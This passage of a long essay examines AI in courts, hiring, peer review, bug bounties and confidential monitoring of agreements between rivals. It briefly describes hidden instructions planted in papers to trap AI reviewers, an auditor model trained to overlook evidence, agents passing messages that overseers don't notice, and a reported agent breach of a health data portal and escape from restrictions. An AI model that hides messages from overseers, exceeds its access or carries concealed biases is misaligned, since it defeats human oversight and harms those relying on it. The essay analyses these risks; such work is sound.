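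The experiment shows that AI can apply a known rule to a tidy set of facts more consistently than judges. Much of the work in real trials is finding out what happened when witnesses contradict one another and documents are missing. The judges also knew that nobody's money depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than usual. And judges are sometimes right to depart from a rule, because whoever wrote it didn't foresee the case before them. In an earlier experiment, Posner and Saran gave the older model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal. It followed precedent and was not affected by how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas 31 federal judges had done roughly the opposite. Whether that counts in the model's favour depends on how strictly one thinks judges should follow precedent.

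Consistency is also less valuable when a rule is wrong. Robodebt's software treated everyone with the same records the same way. When 61 judges disagree about a doubtful rule, some will write down what is wrong with it, and a higher court can choose between their answers. If every court used the same model, a mistake in the model would affect every case, and there might be no conflicting judgment to reveal it.

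### Does AI destroy institutions?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They say these institutions last because the people in them have defined roles, question one another and adapt the rules while keeping the public's trust. They argue that AI undermines this by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decisions and isolating people from one another. They think it does so because of how it is built to work, so better intentions alone wouldn't prevent the damage.

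Their claim about expertise is that people who rely on AI stop practising the skills they would need to question it. Robodebt is a poor example, because lawyers and a tribunal member recognised that the debts were unlawful but lacked the power to stop the scheme. The AI arbitrator is a better test, although it is too new to give a result. It was trained on material from arbitrators who had worked through each file themselves. Their successors may spend their careers editing drafts, and may be worse at spotting a bad one because, like lawyers who never drafted contracts as juniors, they lack practice at doing the work themselves.

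Hartzog and Silbey worry that an automatic answer replaces the discussion in which people would notice that a rule doesn't suit the case. Robodebt fits this closely, since nobody at the welfare department had to consider whether the man with 13 fortnights of wages owed A$5,850. In Albania, by contrast, an institution corrected a plan before it took effect. Rama dropped the idea of a closed process after criticism, and the Constitutional Court explained that officials would remain responsible. This is only mild evidence against Hartzog and Silbey, because an announcement is easier to change than a system an office already depends on.

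Robodebt also supports Hartzog and Silbey's point about isolation, because the department sent people to a website and left its helpline number off the first letters. But the roofer would never have met a human arbitrator in a case decided from documents. The AI arbitrator shows him how it has understood his claim and lets him correct it before anyone decides, which many human tribunals don't do. So AI doesn't always reduce contact, and some of the damage that Hartzog and Silbey describe comes from particular designs. They could reply that offices buy AI to save money, and that the designs with the least human attention save the most. The arbitrator's ten hours suggest that this pressure is real.

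The most important reply to them is that they compare AI with institutions at their best. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got inadequate or no legal help for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in the places with data, more than 70 percent of debt-collection lawsuits ended in a default judgment, which usually means the defendant never responded and no judge examined whether the debt was real. People run these courts, but most of these defendants get no more deliberation than people got under Robodebt. In Albania, companies that lost a rigged tender might welcome a machine that couldn't take bribes.

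This reply is persuasive where the alternative to AI is no hearing at all. A woman who is sued for a debt she has already paid would be better off with a free AI adviser that finds the receipt and writes her answer to the court. The reply is less persuasive as an argument for letting AI make the decision, because her problem is that nobody hears her side, and a faster decision-maker could issue default judgments at even lower cost. Giving every defendant an adviser would burden courts with many more machine-written filings, but it would help people contest decisions, an ability that Robodebt took away.

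The reply also depends on AI not sharing the faults of the office that uses it. Diella belongs to an agency whose leaders face corruption charges, and the system in the Emirates will work towards whatever goals the government sets. AI is most likely to improve a bad office if someone independent of that office controls the system and can see its records.

### What courts do besides settling disputes

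The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that a judge's job includes interpreting the constitution and the statutes and giving force to the values in them, as well as making peace between the parties. When a court explains in public why a builder had to pay for a delay, other builders and their customers learn what the law requires, and many of them can settle their own disagreements without suing. Legislators learn how their statute works and can change it if they dislike the result.

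Private arbitration produces little of this. Whether or not the roofer gets his $18,000, the next roofer learns nothing from the outcome. That was true long before AI, but if AI makes arbitration much cheaper, more disputes will leave the courts and judges will have fewer chances to develop the law. An arbitrator's software trained on 1,500 old awards would keep applying their answers, and there would be fewer new judgments to show that those answers were out of date.

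Courts also have to answer for their decisions. A judge signs her reasons, a higher court can reverse her, and most countries have a procedure for removing her if she takes bribes. An AI system can give reasons too, but they may not describe what led to its answer, and it has no job or reputation to lose. The Albanian court's solution is to hold the official responsible, which works only if the official understands the decision well enough to defend it. Australia's royal commission could question ministers and civil servants under oath about what they had known. Their answers showed that the scheme had survived because people ignored warnings, which nobody could have learned from the software.

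Robodebt ended because courts can establish publicly that a government practice is unlawful, as well as settle individual disputes. Carney's 2017 ruling cancelled one recipient's debt, but decisions at his level of the tribunal weren't public, so other recipients couldn't rely on it. When Victoria Legal Aid brought its first case to the Federal Court, the department cancelled the woman's debt and the case ended without a ruling. The department then dropped Deanna Amato's debt and returned her money, but her lawyers continued the case, partly over the interest she was owed, although she had almost nothing left to gain. As a result, the government had to concede in open court that her debt had never had a legal basis, and hundreds of thousands of other people could ask for their money back.

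## Hiring, peer review and bug reports when submissions cost nothing to write

Deanna Amato's lawyers spent months on her case against the Australian government. Few people would go to that trouble over a claim they expected to lose, so the effort of suing deters many weak cases. Employers, scientific conferences and software projects also rely on the effort of preparing a submission to deter weak ones, and AI is making much of that effort unnecessary.

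### Effort as a filter

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly, if the action is harder for people who lack that quality. Suppose a job is worth 100 to whoever gets it. Writing a good application takes time and effort worth 60 to a strong candidate and 120 to a weak one, because the weak candidate has to look up what the strong one already knows. If the employer hires anyone who sends a good application, a strong candidate gains 40 by applying and a weak one would lose 20. Only strong candidates apply, so the employer doesn't need to test them.

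Now AI cuts the effort of applying to 1 for strong and weak candidates alike. If there are ten jobs, ten strong candidates and 90 weak ones, all 100 apply. The employer can't tell them apart and chooses at random. Each candidate has a one in ten chance of a job worth 10, so the expected gain of 1 just covers the effort. On average, only one of the ten new employees will be strong.

Candidates now spend 100 worth of effort in total on applications, down from 600. But the employer gets nine weak employees in place of strong ones, so the change is a loss overall if a strong employee is worth at least 56 more to the employer than a weak one (500 ÷ 9). Applications would still separate strong candidates from weak ones if AI mainly helped the strong ones and a good application still took a weak candidate more than 100 worth of effort. Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes work by the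 economist Bo Cowgill, who finds that AI can hide differences in skill under some conditions and make them clearer under others.

The effort of writing a submission also keeps the number of submissions low enough for people to read them, which matters even if every submission is good.

### Cover letters on a freelance site

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests whether cover letters worked as Spence's theory predicts. It uses records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The records cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. A language model scored proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had understood the task. Applicants got no credit for tailoring a proposal if they had sent nearly the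 same text to another employer.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because freelancers who put in more effort wrote better-tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job. After ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the freelancer would finish. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

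Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed the letters from it to estimate whom employers would hire if letters meant nothing. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Wages fall by 5 percent, but the combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1 percent, partly because freelancers no longer spend time writing letters and employers pay less.

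Employers in the simulation can't find a new way to judge candidates, but real employers did. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the site's own AI writing tool and found that employers began to give more weight to freelancers' past work on the platform. They found no evidence that wages or the rate of matches changed. Both studies could be right, since employers could hire as many people at the same pay and still choose less able ones. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a freelancer's visible record explains only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, which would make it a poor substitute for the letter.

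Beginners have the most to lose from this change in the freelance market. In the later period, 84 percent of the freelancers who applied had not yet won a job on the site. But the old filter was unfair too, because it favoured people who write well over people who program well. Cui and colleagues found that access to the AI tool raised applicants' chances of hearing back from employers and improved the weakest writers' letters most. However, in *Labor market signals* (2026), a paper accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics, AI helped weaker applicants most but didn't get them more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that have little influence on recruiters.

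### Peer review at the AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at large conferences, where other researchers review each paper without pay. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The field was growing quickly anyway, so AI writing tools explain only part of the increase. Hiemstra (2026) puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, but that figure comes from social media posts, not the organisers. If each paper needed three four-hour reviews, reviewers would spend 720,000 hours on them, or about 400 years of full-time work.

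Many reviewers already use AI. ICLR banned AI-generated reviews for its 2026 meeting, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that a detection tool classed more than 21 percent of the 75,000 reviews as machine-written. Reviewers also miss obvious signs of AI in papers. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, examined 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, even though at least three reviewers should have read each paper. Those 51 are only about one percent of the papers examined, and a false citation doesn't prove that a paper's results are wrong.

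The organisers of ICML 2026 tried a stricter approach. Authors who submit papers to the conference have to review other people's. Some reviewers were banned from using AI, while others could use it to understand a paper but not to judge it or write the review. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make an AI system insert telltale phrases into a review. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical essay on the affair, says the organisers flagged about 800 reviews, checked each by hand and rejected some 500 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 2 percent of authors were caught.

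The trap caught only reviewers who gave a paper's file directly to an AI system and left the telltale phrases in the review, so it may have missed others who broke the ban. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* predicts that next year's reviewers will check for hidden instructions before they give a paper to a chatbot. Requiring authors to review makes them do some work for each submission, but AI has made that work easy too. The conferences remain open, but people now have to use scarce time to check the reviewers as well as the papers.

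### The end of curl's bug bounty

The free data-transfer tool curl has billions of installations. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders more than $100,000 for reporting 87 confirmed security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15 percent of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5 percent did. Many reports came from AI and described crashes that had never happened. Stenberg ended the payments on 31 January 2026.

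In Spence's terms, curl removed the prize when it ended its bug bounty. Reports kept coming at about twice the 2025 rate, perhaps because people also want credit for finding a flaw, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed was back to 15 to 16 percent. Although the improvement followed the end of the bounty, he told Elektroniktidningen, in *New problem*, that the main reason was better AI tools, since many other projects saw the same improvement.

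Better reports did not reduce the workload. According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), each report takes hours to days to assess. At six hours each, one report a day would take 42 hours a week, a full-time job for one person. In October curl received about ten a day for a while, which would need ten people at that rate. Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that people should now report all but the most serious flaws publicly, so that volunteers could help assess them. He admits that this gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws before users have a fix.

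Curl closed its bounty, the quality of reports recovered, and curl changed how it handles them. According to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026), Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty programme on 1 October 2026, until at least early 2027, because most automated submissions were invalid. Google was still paying for reports, so money may attract bad ones. But the Ruby, Node and Rails projects also paid bounties in 2025 and saw no meaningful rise in reports, according to figures Stenberg cites from HackerOne, the platform that handles curl's reports.

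### Courts and public comments

Court data is better evidence of careless AI use than of overload. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. The list covers only filings where somebody noticed the problem, so it doesn't measure how much extra work courts now have. Judges can fine lawyers for such mistakes, which makes carelessness expensive again. People who represent themselves have no law licence to lose, and they may also most need AI's help to get to court.

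American government agencies have to invite public comments on most new rules, and they had trouble with mass submissions before language models were common. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a 19-year-old student had submitted under invented names.

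Officials could at least sort many of those comments, because they repeated the same text. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a health-care proposal from Idaho. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received, and people he surveyed couldn't tell them from human ones. An agency is supposed to weigh arguments, not count them, so fake comments needn't change its decision, but someone still has to read a thousand differently worded comments to find the one that identifies a mistake in the rule. Overload could therefore weaken public comment as a way for people to correct an agency, even if officials still wanted to listen.

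### Fees and limits

A fee can help replace the effort that AI has removed, but only if someone still checks the applications. Without checking, strong and weak candidates in the example of the ten jobs would pay the same amount for the same chance, so a fee might reduce the number of applications but wouldn't change the mix. If checking gives a strong candidate an 80 percent chance of a job worth 100 and a weak one a 5 percent chance, applying is worth 80 to the first and 5 to the second, so a fee of 10 deters only the weak one.

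Britain charged fees for employment tribunal claims from 2013 to 2017. A worker with a simple claim for unpaid wages had to pay £390 to reach a hearing, even if her employer owed her only £500. Claims fell by about two-thirds, and the share that succeeded fell rather than rose. The Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful because they kept people from getting justice. Courts can waive fees for the poor, but then someone has to check who qualifies.

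Stenberg rejected a fee for bug reports because collecting money from around the world would be a burden and some people with real findings wouldn't pay. But for a month in the summer of 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with a paid support contract, according to Root.cz's *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách, vývojáři chtějí klid* (2026). This gave the maintainers a rest but shut out the independent researchers who had found many of the flaws.

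Submission limits take less work to run. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week* that in October curl began allowing each contributor only two proposed code changes at a time. It is too early to know whether quality has improved, and the limit also slows down the most productive contributors. In hiring, a limit could restore some of the information that cover letters used to provide. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that letters signalled interest in a job as well as quality. Someone who can apply for only five jobs will choose the ones she wants most, but a limit of five would be hard on an unemployed person who usually needs fifty attempts. Applicants could also get around the limit by opening several accounts, unless the site checks their identity.

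### Identity checks, interviews and AI screening

Identity checks would have stopped most of the fake comments on net neutrality. But they can also silence people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants to comment on a rule her company opposes, and they don't stop a real person from submitting work that a machine wrote. ICLR's senior reviewers can see who wrote each review, yet thousands of reviewers still seem to have used AI to write theirs. Stenberg publicly ridiculed people who sent curl invented reports, but in January curl still received seven reports in sixteen hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026).

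Interviews are harder for a candidate to automate, though some candidates read out AI-generated answers during video calls. The main drawback of interviews is the time they take. Interviewing 63 applicants for 20 minutes each would take 21 hours, for a coding job that pays about $108. Employers therefore interview only a few applicants and still need a way to choose them. In-person interviews are also difficult for people who live far away or can't leave a child or a job.

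AI interviewers could make it affordable to interview every applicant. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI or a human interviewer, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 percent more job offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later. The experiment shows that AI can draw useful information out of people, but it didn't test what happens when applicants send an AI to answer for them.

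AI screening of written submissions works best when a computer can test the result. A proposed change to curl's code has to pass about 200 automated checks before a maintainer looks at it. In January, Stenberg said this had kept code changes from causing the kind of trouble the project had with vulnerability reports. By October he was also complaining about the quality of AI-assisted code changes, so passing the checks is not always enough.

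It is harder to test whether a flaw endangers users. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. One report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. An AI screener that also mistook ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities would have passed most of these reports on to people, who would then bear the cost of reviewing them. In his slides, Stenberg quotes a security vendor's example in which a scan cost $315 and reviewing its 3,560 findings would cost $128,000 in staff time.

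AI screeners may also favour writing like their own. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that a language model was 23 to 60 percent more likely to shortlist candidates who had used the same model to write their CVs than equally qualified people who had written their own. Such a screener would leave the employer with less to read, but it would reject some good candidates because they wrote their own CVs.

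## AI monitoring of agreements between rivals

Rivals usually can't easily check whether the other side is keeping an agreement. If two AI companies agreed to slow down, the records needed to check each company's compliance would also contain its best ideas, so neither would want the other to read them. An AI system might solve this problem by reading each company's records and reporting only whether that company had kept the agreement.

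### Two ways to inspect secrets

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) includes this idea among six tools for helping people act together. Forethought, a research organisation, lists them roughly from the easiest to build to the hardest:

- fast facilitation, in which AI interviews the members of a group and drafts a decision they can accept
- automated negotiation between AI delegates
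- cheap arbitration by a neutral AI
- background networking, in which AI looks for people who would gain from meeting one another
- structured transparency, in which AI compares an institution's public claims with its internal records
- confidential monitoring, in which AI checks one party's promise to another without revealing either party's secrets

Structured transparency is meant to help the public hold institutions to account. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon accounting software led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. If the Post Office had been required to deposit its internal records on a secure computer, an AI system could have compared engineers' error reports with the Post Office's claims that the software was reliable. The system would have alerted human investigators to the contradiction, and people would not have had to read most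 of the records.

In the simplest version of AI monitoring, an existing watchdog uses AI to search records it already has the right to see, which Forethought thinks is largely possible today. In a more ambitious version, institutions deposit records continuously and no human can open the full set. This would probably need new laws. A dishonest institution could deposit doctored records, and a false alarm could ruin the reputation of a department that makes only ordinary mistakes. Forethought suggests letting an accused institution respond by giving the AI more data.

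Confidential monitoring is for parties that have made a deal. Suppose companies A and B each own 100,000 AI chips and promise to use at most 60,000 of them to train new models. They jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the question it will answer. Company A opens its job logs, electricity bills and customer records to the auditor. The logs show 60,000 chips training models and 40,000 serving customers. But the customer traffic would keep only 10,000 chips busy, so the auditor asks what the other 30,000 are doing.

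In its report, the auditor answers the agreed question and describes how complete its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. Both companies get the report, and the auditor deletes its copy of A's data. Company B learns whether A broke the limit but nothing about how A trains its models.

### What would make both sides trust the auditor

Company A has to believe that the auditor won't leak its secrets, and Company B has to believe that A can't fool the auditor. Both need to know that the auditor is running the software they agreed on. Some secure chips can prove this by using a hidden key to sign a statement of what software they have loaded. But the signature doesn't show that the software is fair. If A had trained the auditor's AI model to overlook certain evidence, B might find nothing suspicious in the code. The companies could reduce this risk by using two auditors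 from unrelated developers and investigating whenever the auditors disagreed.

Honest yes-or-no answers can together leak secrets, even though each reveals little. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20), so the companies would have to fix the questions in advance and limit how many either could add later.

Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that would measure the plutonium in a container and show only a green or red light. The country that owned the plutonium didn't want inspectors to take the equipment home, since it might have recorded secrets, but the inspectors couldn't trust equipment that stayed behind. One solution is to build several identical devices, choose one at random for the measurement, and let the inspectors take the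 others apart. The same could work for an AI auditor. If the inspected side tampered with one machine out of ten, the inspectors would have only a 10 percent chance of choosing it for the audit. Otherwise, they would take it apart and probably find the tampering. The three parties never put their plutonium-measuring system into regular use, however.

The hardest thing to prove is that A has shown the auditor everything. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record the state of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a sample of the chips. If A secretly used 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for forbidden training, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But they would find nothing if the 5,000 chips were in a building they didn't know about. To rule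 that out, someone would have to track chip sales and look for unexplained power use, which depends more on governments than on the auditor.

Forethought considers confidential monitoring technically difficult because the most useful versions must be very reliable. It suggests starting with financial audits, supply chains, and checks on whether a company in a lawsuit is withholding only documents it may legally keep private. One of its proposed first projects is an auditor that tries to determine whether the records it examines are real or part of an elaborate fake.

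Deleting the data also makes the auditor's mistakes harder to correct. If the auditor wrongly accuses A, B has no evidence to examine, and A can clear its name only by revealing its secrets or persuading B to accept another audit. The companies could have A keep a sealed copy of everything the first auditor saw, which a second auditor could open if either company objected.

### How much monitoring is enough

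Game theory gives a rough idea of how good monitoring has to be. Suppose companies A and B decide each year whether to keep to the limit. If both keep to it, each gets 3. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both cheat, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep to the limit than if they both cheat.

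The prospect of future cooperation can keep them honest if they expect to go on playing. Assume that neither company ever keeps to the limit again once the auditor has detected a cheat, and that there is no other way to find one out. Let δ be the weight a company puts on next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.8, getting 3 every year is worth 15 in total (3 ÷ 0.2), and getting 1 every year is worth 5. A company that cheats once gains 2 immediately. If its chance of detection is q, it also has a chance q of being 10 worse off from next year, which counts as a loss of 8q today. Cheating doesn't pay if 8q is at least 2, so the auditor needs a 25 percent chance of detecting it. For any δ, the condition is

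q ≥ (1 − δ)(5 − 3) / (δ(3 − 1))

The required chance of detection falls to 11 percent when δ is 0.9 and rises to 67 percent when δ is 0.6. At 0.5 it is 100 percent, and below that even a perfect auditor can't deter the companies from cheating. The 25 percent needed at 0.8 is quite a low standard. In the example with 5,000 secret chips, inspectors would meet it by examining six chips at random, provided they knew where all the chips were.

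More frequent inspections help if the gains from cheating arrive gradually. A δ of 0.5 over a year is equivalent to about 0.94 over a month. If a cheater's gains arrive evenly over the year, monthly inspections with a 6 percent chance of detection are enough to deter it. But if a brief lead decides everything, a company could win within the first month and have no reason to care about later cooperation. Suppose δ is 0.8 and cheating once is worth 50 instead of 5. The cheater then gains 47 and later loses only 8, even if detection is certain.

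Detecting preparations works better in such cases, because a company caught in time gains nothing from cheating. At a δ of 0.5, cooperation is worth 6 to each company. A company caught preparing gets 2, the value of a future without the agreement, and one that isn't caught gets 8 from cheating once. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile if the chance of early detection is at least a third, whereas detection after the fact would have to be certain. With a prize of 50, the chance of early detection would have to be at least 92 percent. That is difficult but not impossible, since a large data centre takes a long time to build and uses a great deal of electricity.

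The formula assumes that the auditor never accuses an honest company. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a false alarm ends the agreement, two honest companies have only a 60 percent chance of keeping it for ten years. This risk also makes future cooperation worth less to them, so when δ is 0.8 the required chance of detection rises from 25 to 35 percent. The companies could respond to an alarm with a second inspection or a short suspension instead of abandoning the agreement. A milder penalty makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also deters cheating less, so the auditor would have to catch cheating more often.

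### Help for cartels and coups

Monitoring can strengthen harmful agreements as well as useful ones. Companies that secretly fix prices distrust one another because each could win customers by offering a secret discount, and that distrust protects the public. A confidential AI auditor that read every member's invoices would make the discounts easier to detect and the cartel more stable.

Forethought warns that AI coordination tools could help companies fix prices, criminals form rings, and AI companies collude against the rest of society. A small group could also use them to plot a coup. Plotters have to worry that one of them will talk to the police, and an AI that could read everyone's messages would reassure them. Forethought adds that people could become more selfish and criminal if automated systems replaced social ways of coordinating, because social coordination rewards people for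 being considerate and the automated systems might not. It also matters who gets the tools first, and Forethought expects wealthy users to benefit more than whole societies by default.

Background networking shows how hard it is to make these tools safe. Companies and governments can use it for surveillance if they can read what everyone wants, but if nobody can read this, criminals can find one another unobserved. Forethought doesn't know how best to solve this.

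Forethought still favours building carefully chosen versions of these tools, arguing that the world may need better coordination to manage powerful AI safely, and that someone will build such tools anyway with less thought for the risks. The second argument is weaker for confidential monitoring than for the other tools, because Forethought doubts that commercial demand would be enough to get it built. A regulator could reduce the danger by requiring auditors to register who was monitoring whom and which promise they were checking. The regulator wouldn't need to see the confidential information, and it could refuse to register a cartel, but a cartel that ran its own auditor would have no reason to register.

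### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

If commercial demand is too weak, governments may have to pay for the technology. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding some of the components through *Scaling Trust*, a programme with a budget of nearly £50 million. The programme aims to enable AI agents to find partners, negotiate and verify agreements securely on people's behalf. Obadia (2026), who directs it, imagines many agents that each hold their owner's private information, instead of one all-knowing AI. This resembles Krier's vision of a market run by delegates, but the programme concentrates on security, which Krier mostly takes for granted.

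ARIA leaves it to others to make agents more intelligent or better aligned. In the first version of its programme thesis, it argues that research on coordination can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents, and describes two kinds of technology that could make them trustworthy enough to deal with. Programmable cryptography allows computers to calculate with encrypted data, so an auditor could in principle answer a question without anyone decrypting the records, but it is still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware is practical now but gives weaker guarantees. ARIA would use hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography when more is at stake and either the calculation is small or people can wait for the result. Neither technology is ready for auditing all the computing done by a leading AI company, because the stakes would be very high and the calculation enormous.

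Some of the proposed tests are close to what A and B would need. In one, two agents negotiate by sharing private data through hardware guaranteed to erase it if they don't reach a deal. ARIA also lists things agents could do that people couldn't, including sending messages that overseers don't notice. An auditor with that ability could leak A's secrets in a report that looked harmless.

So far the programme has produced more projects than results. ARIA funded 14 short exploratory studies between December 2025 and February 2026. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one that examined whether AI agents that don't trust each other can design a contract and keep to it. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the first main group, which has seven projects on tools and two teams working on theory. Part of the theory concerns "self-proving" models, which learn to give a proof with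 each answer. If that worked for audits, A and B could check the proof instead of trusting the auditor's judgement.

The main test will be the Arena, where teams' agents will compete for prizes while others try to break their security. ARIA planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027. Andon Labs, which ran Claude's shops with Anthropic, is one of the companies building it. The contract is worth up to £10 million over three years, according to a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. Agreements between AI companies or governments are not the programme's main purpose. ARIA told applicants that it is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety would be at a disadvantage.

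### What could be verified in 2026

People tried several ways of slowing AI development in 2026 without waiting for such tools. In July, AI industry employees called for a slowdown in a letter. Employees can't make promises for their companies, so the letter contained no commitments that an auditor could check. They could still help monitor an agreement that their employers made, because they would be among the first to notice a secret training run. If they could report it safely, detection would be more likely, even without new technology.

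In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. This commitment is the easiest to verify, since the evaluators know whether a company has let them in, but it is less certain what they can tell everyone else. Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove most of the evidence that METR found most useful in its November assessment, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want to know what that evidence was.

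Coordination on pace would be much closer to the agreement between A and B. Evaluators inside each company could check whether it was keeping to a limit on training if they could see how it used all its chips. But they couldn't tell from chip use whether the companies were slowing down for safety or to keep prices high, which is the collusion Forethought fears. Competition authorities would probably have to approve such an agreement and see the evaluators' findings.

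On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor can verify all of this, but a company could have excellent controls and still develop AI as fast as it can. The accord is also voluntary and legally unenforceable. In the model, detection deters cheating only because the cheat loses future cooperation, so a better auditor makes no difference if a bad audit has no consequences. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported.

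The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology "super intelligence" or AI. Neither government promised to slow down AI development. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would require a warning or what information each side would share.

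In November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that a dialogue between the US and China on AI had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Neither government could see what the other left out.

Some failures to warn would be easy to discover. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions an OpenAI agent that, according to the Australian government, breached one of its health data portals. If an American agent did the same in China, the Chinese operators might well find traces of it. But an agent that escaped its restrictions and stayed inside an American company's network would leave nothing for China to find. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first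 have to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. Without such reporting, a government could fail to warn its rival simply because its own companies hadn't told it.

Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent told CNBC. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Of everything the two governments agreed in 2026, this would be the hardest to verify. An inspector would need access to military command systems, which neither country is likely to give a rival or an AI auditor. Seeing a human in the control room wouldn't prove that people were making the decisions, since an officer could technically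 satisfy the agreement by approving every target in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear limits on which decisions people must make.

A real limit on the pace of AI would be easier to check, but rivalry makes it harder to agree on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

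How much monitoring could help depends on how valuable a lead in AI is. If countries gain from AI over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a government that cheated for a few months would gain little before its rival responded, and even mediocre inspections might deter it. But if a few months' lead could become permanent because AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, only very reliable early detection would be enough. Before settling that question, governments could exchange lists of their largest data centres and compare them with satellite images and chip sales. A site missing from the list would be an early warning, even if the two sides hadn't yet agreed to any limits on what the data centres may do.

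## AI agents that organise themselves

Rivals need an auditor because each keeps its own goals and might gain by cheating. AI systems may instead be able to stop being rivals by merging into a single system, as Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested in *trade or merge?* (2008). Companies that merge avoid some of the transaction costs of trading with each other, but the larger firm has more trouble with managers and staff who pursue their own interests. Two AI systems could merge by creating a third that pursues a combination of their goals, and this third system might have no staff whose interests differ from its own.

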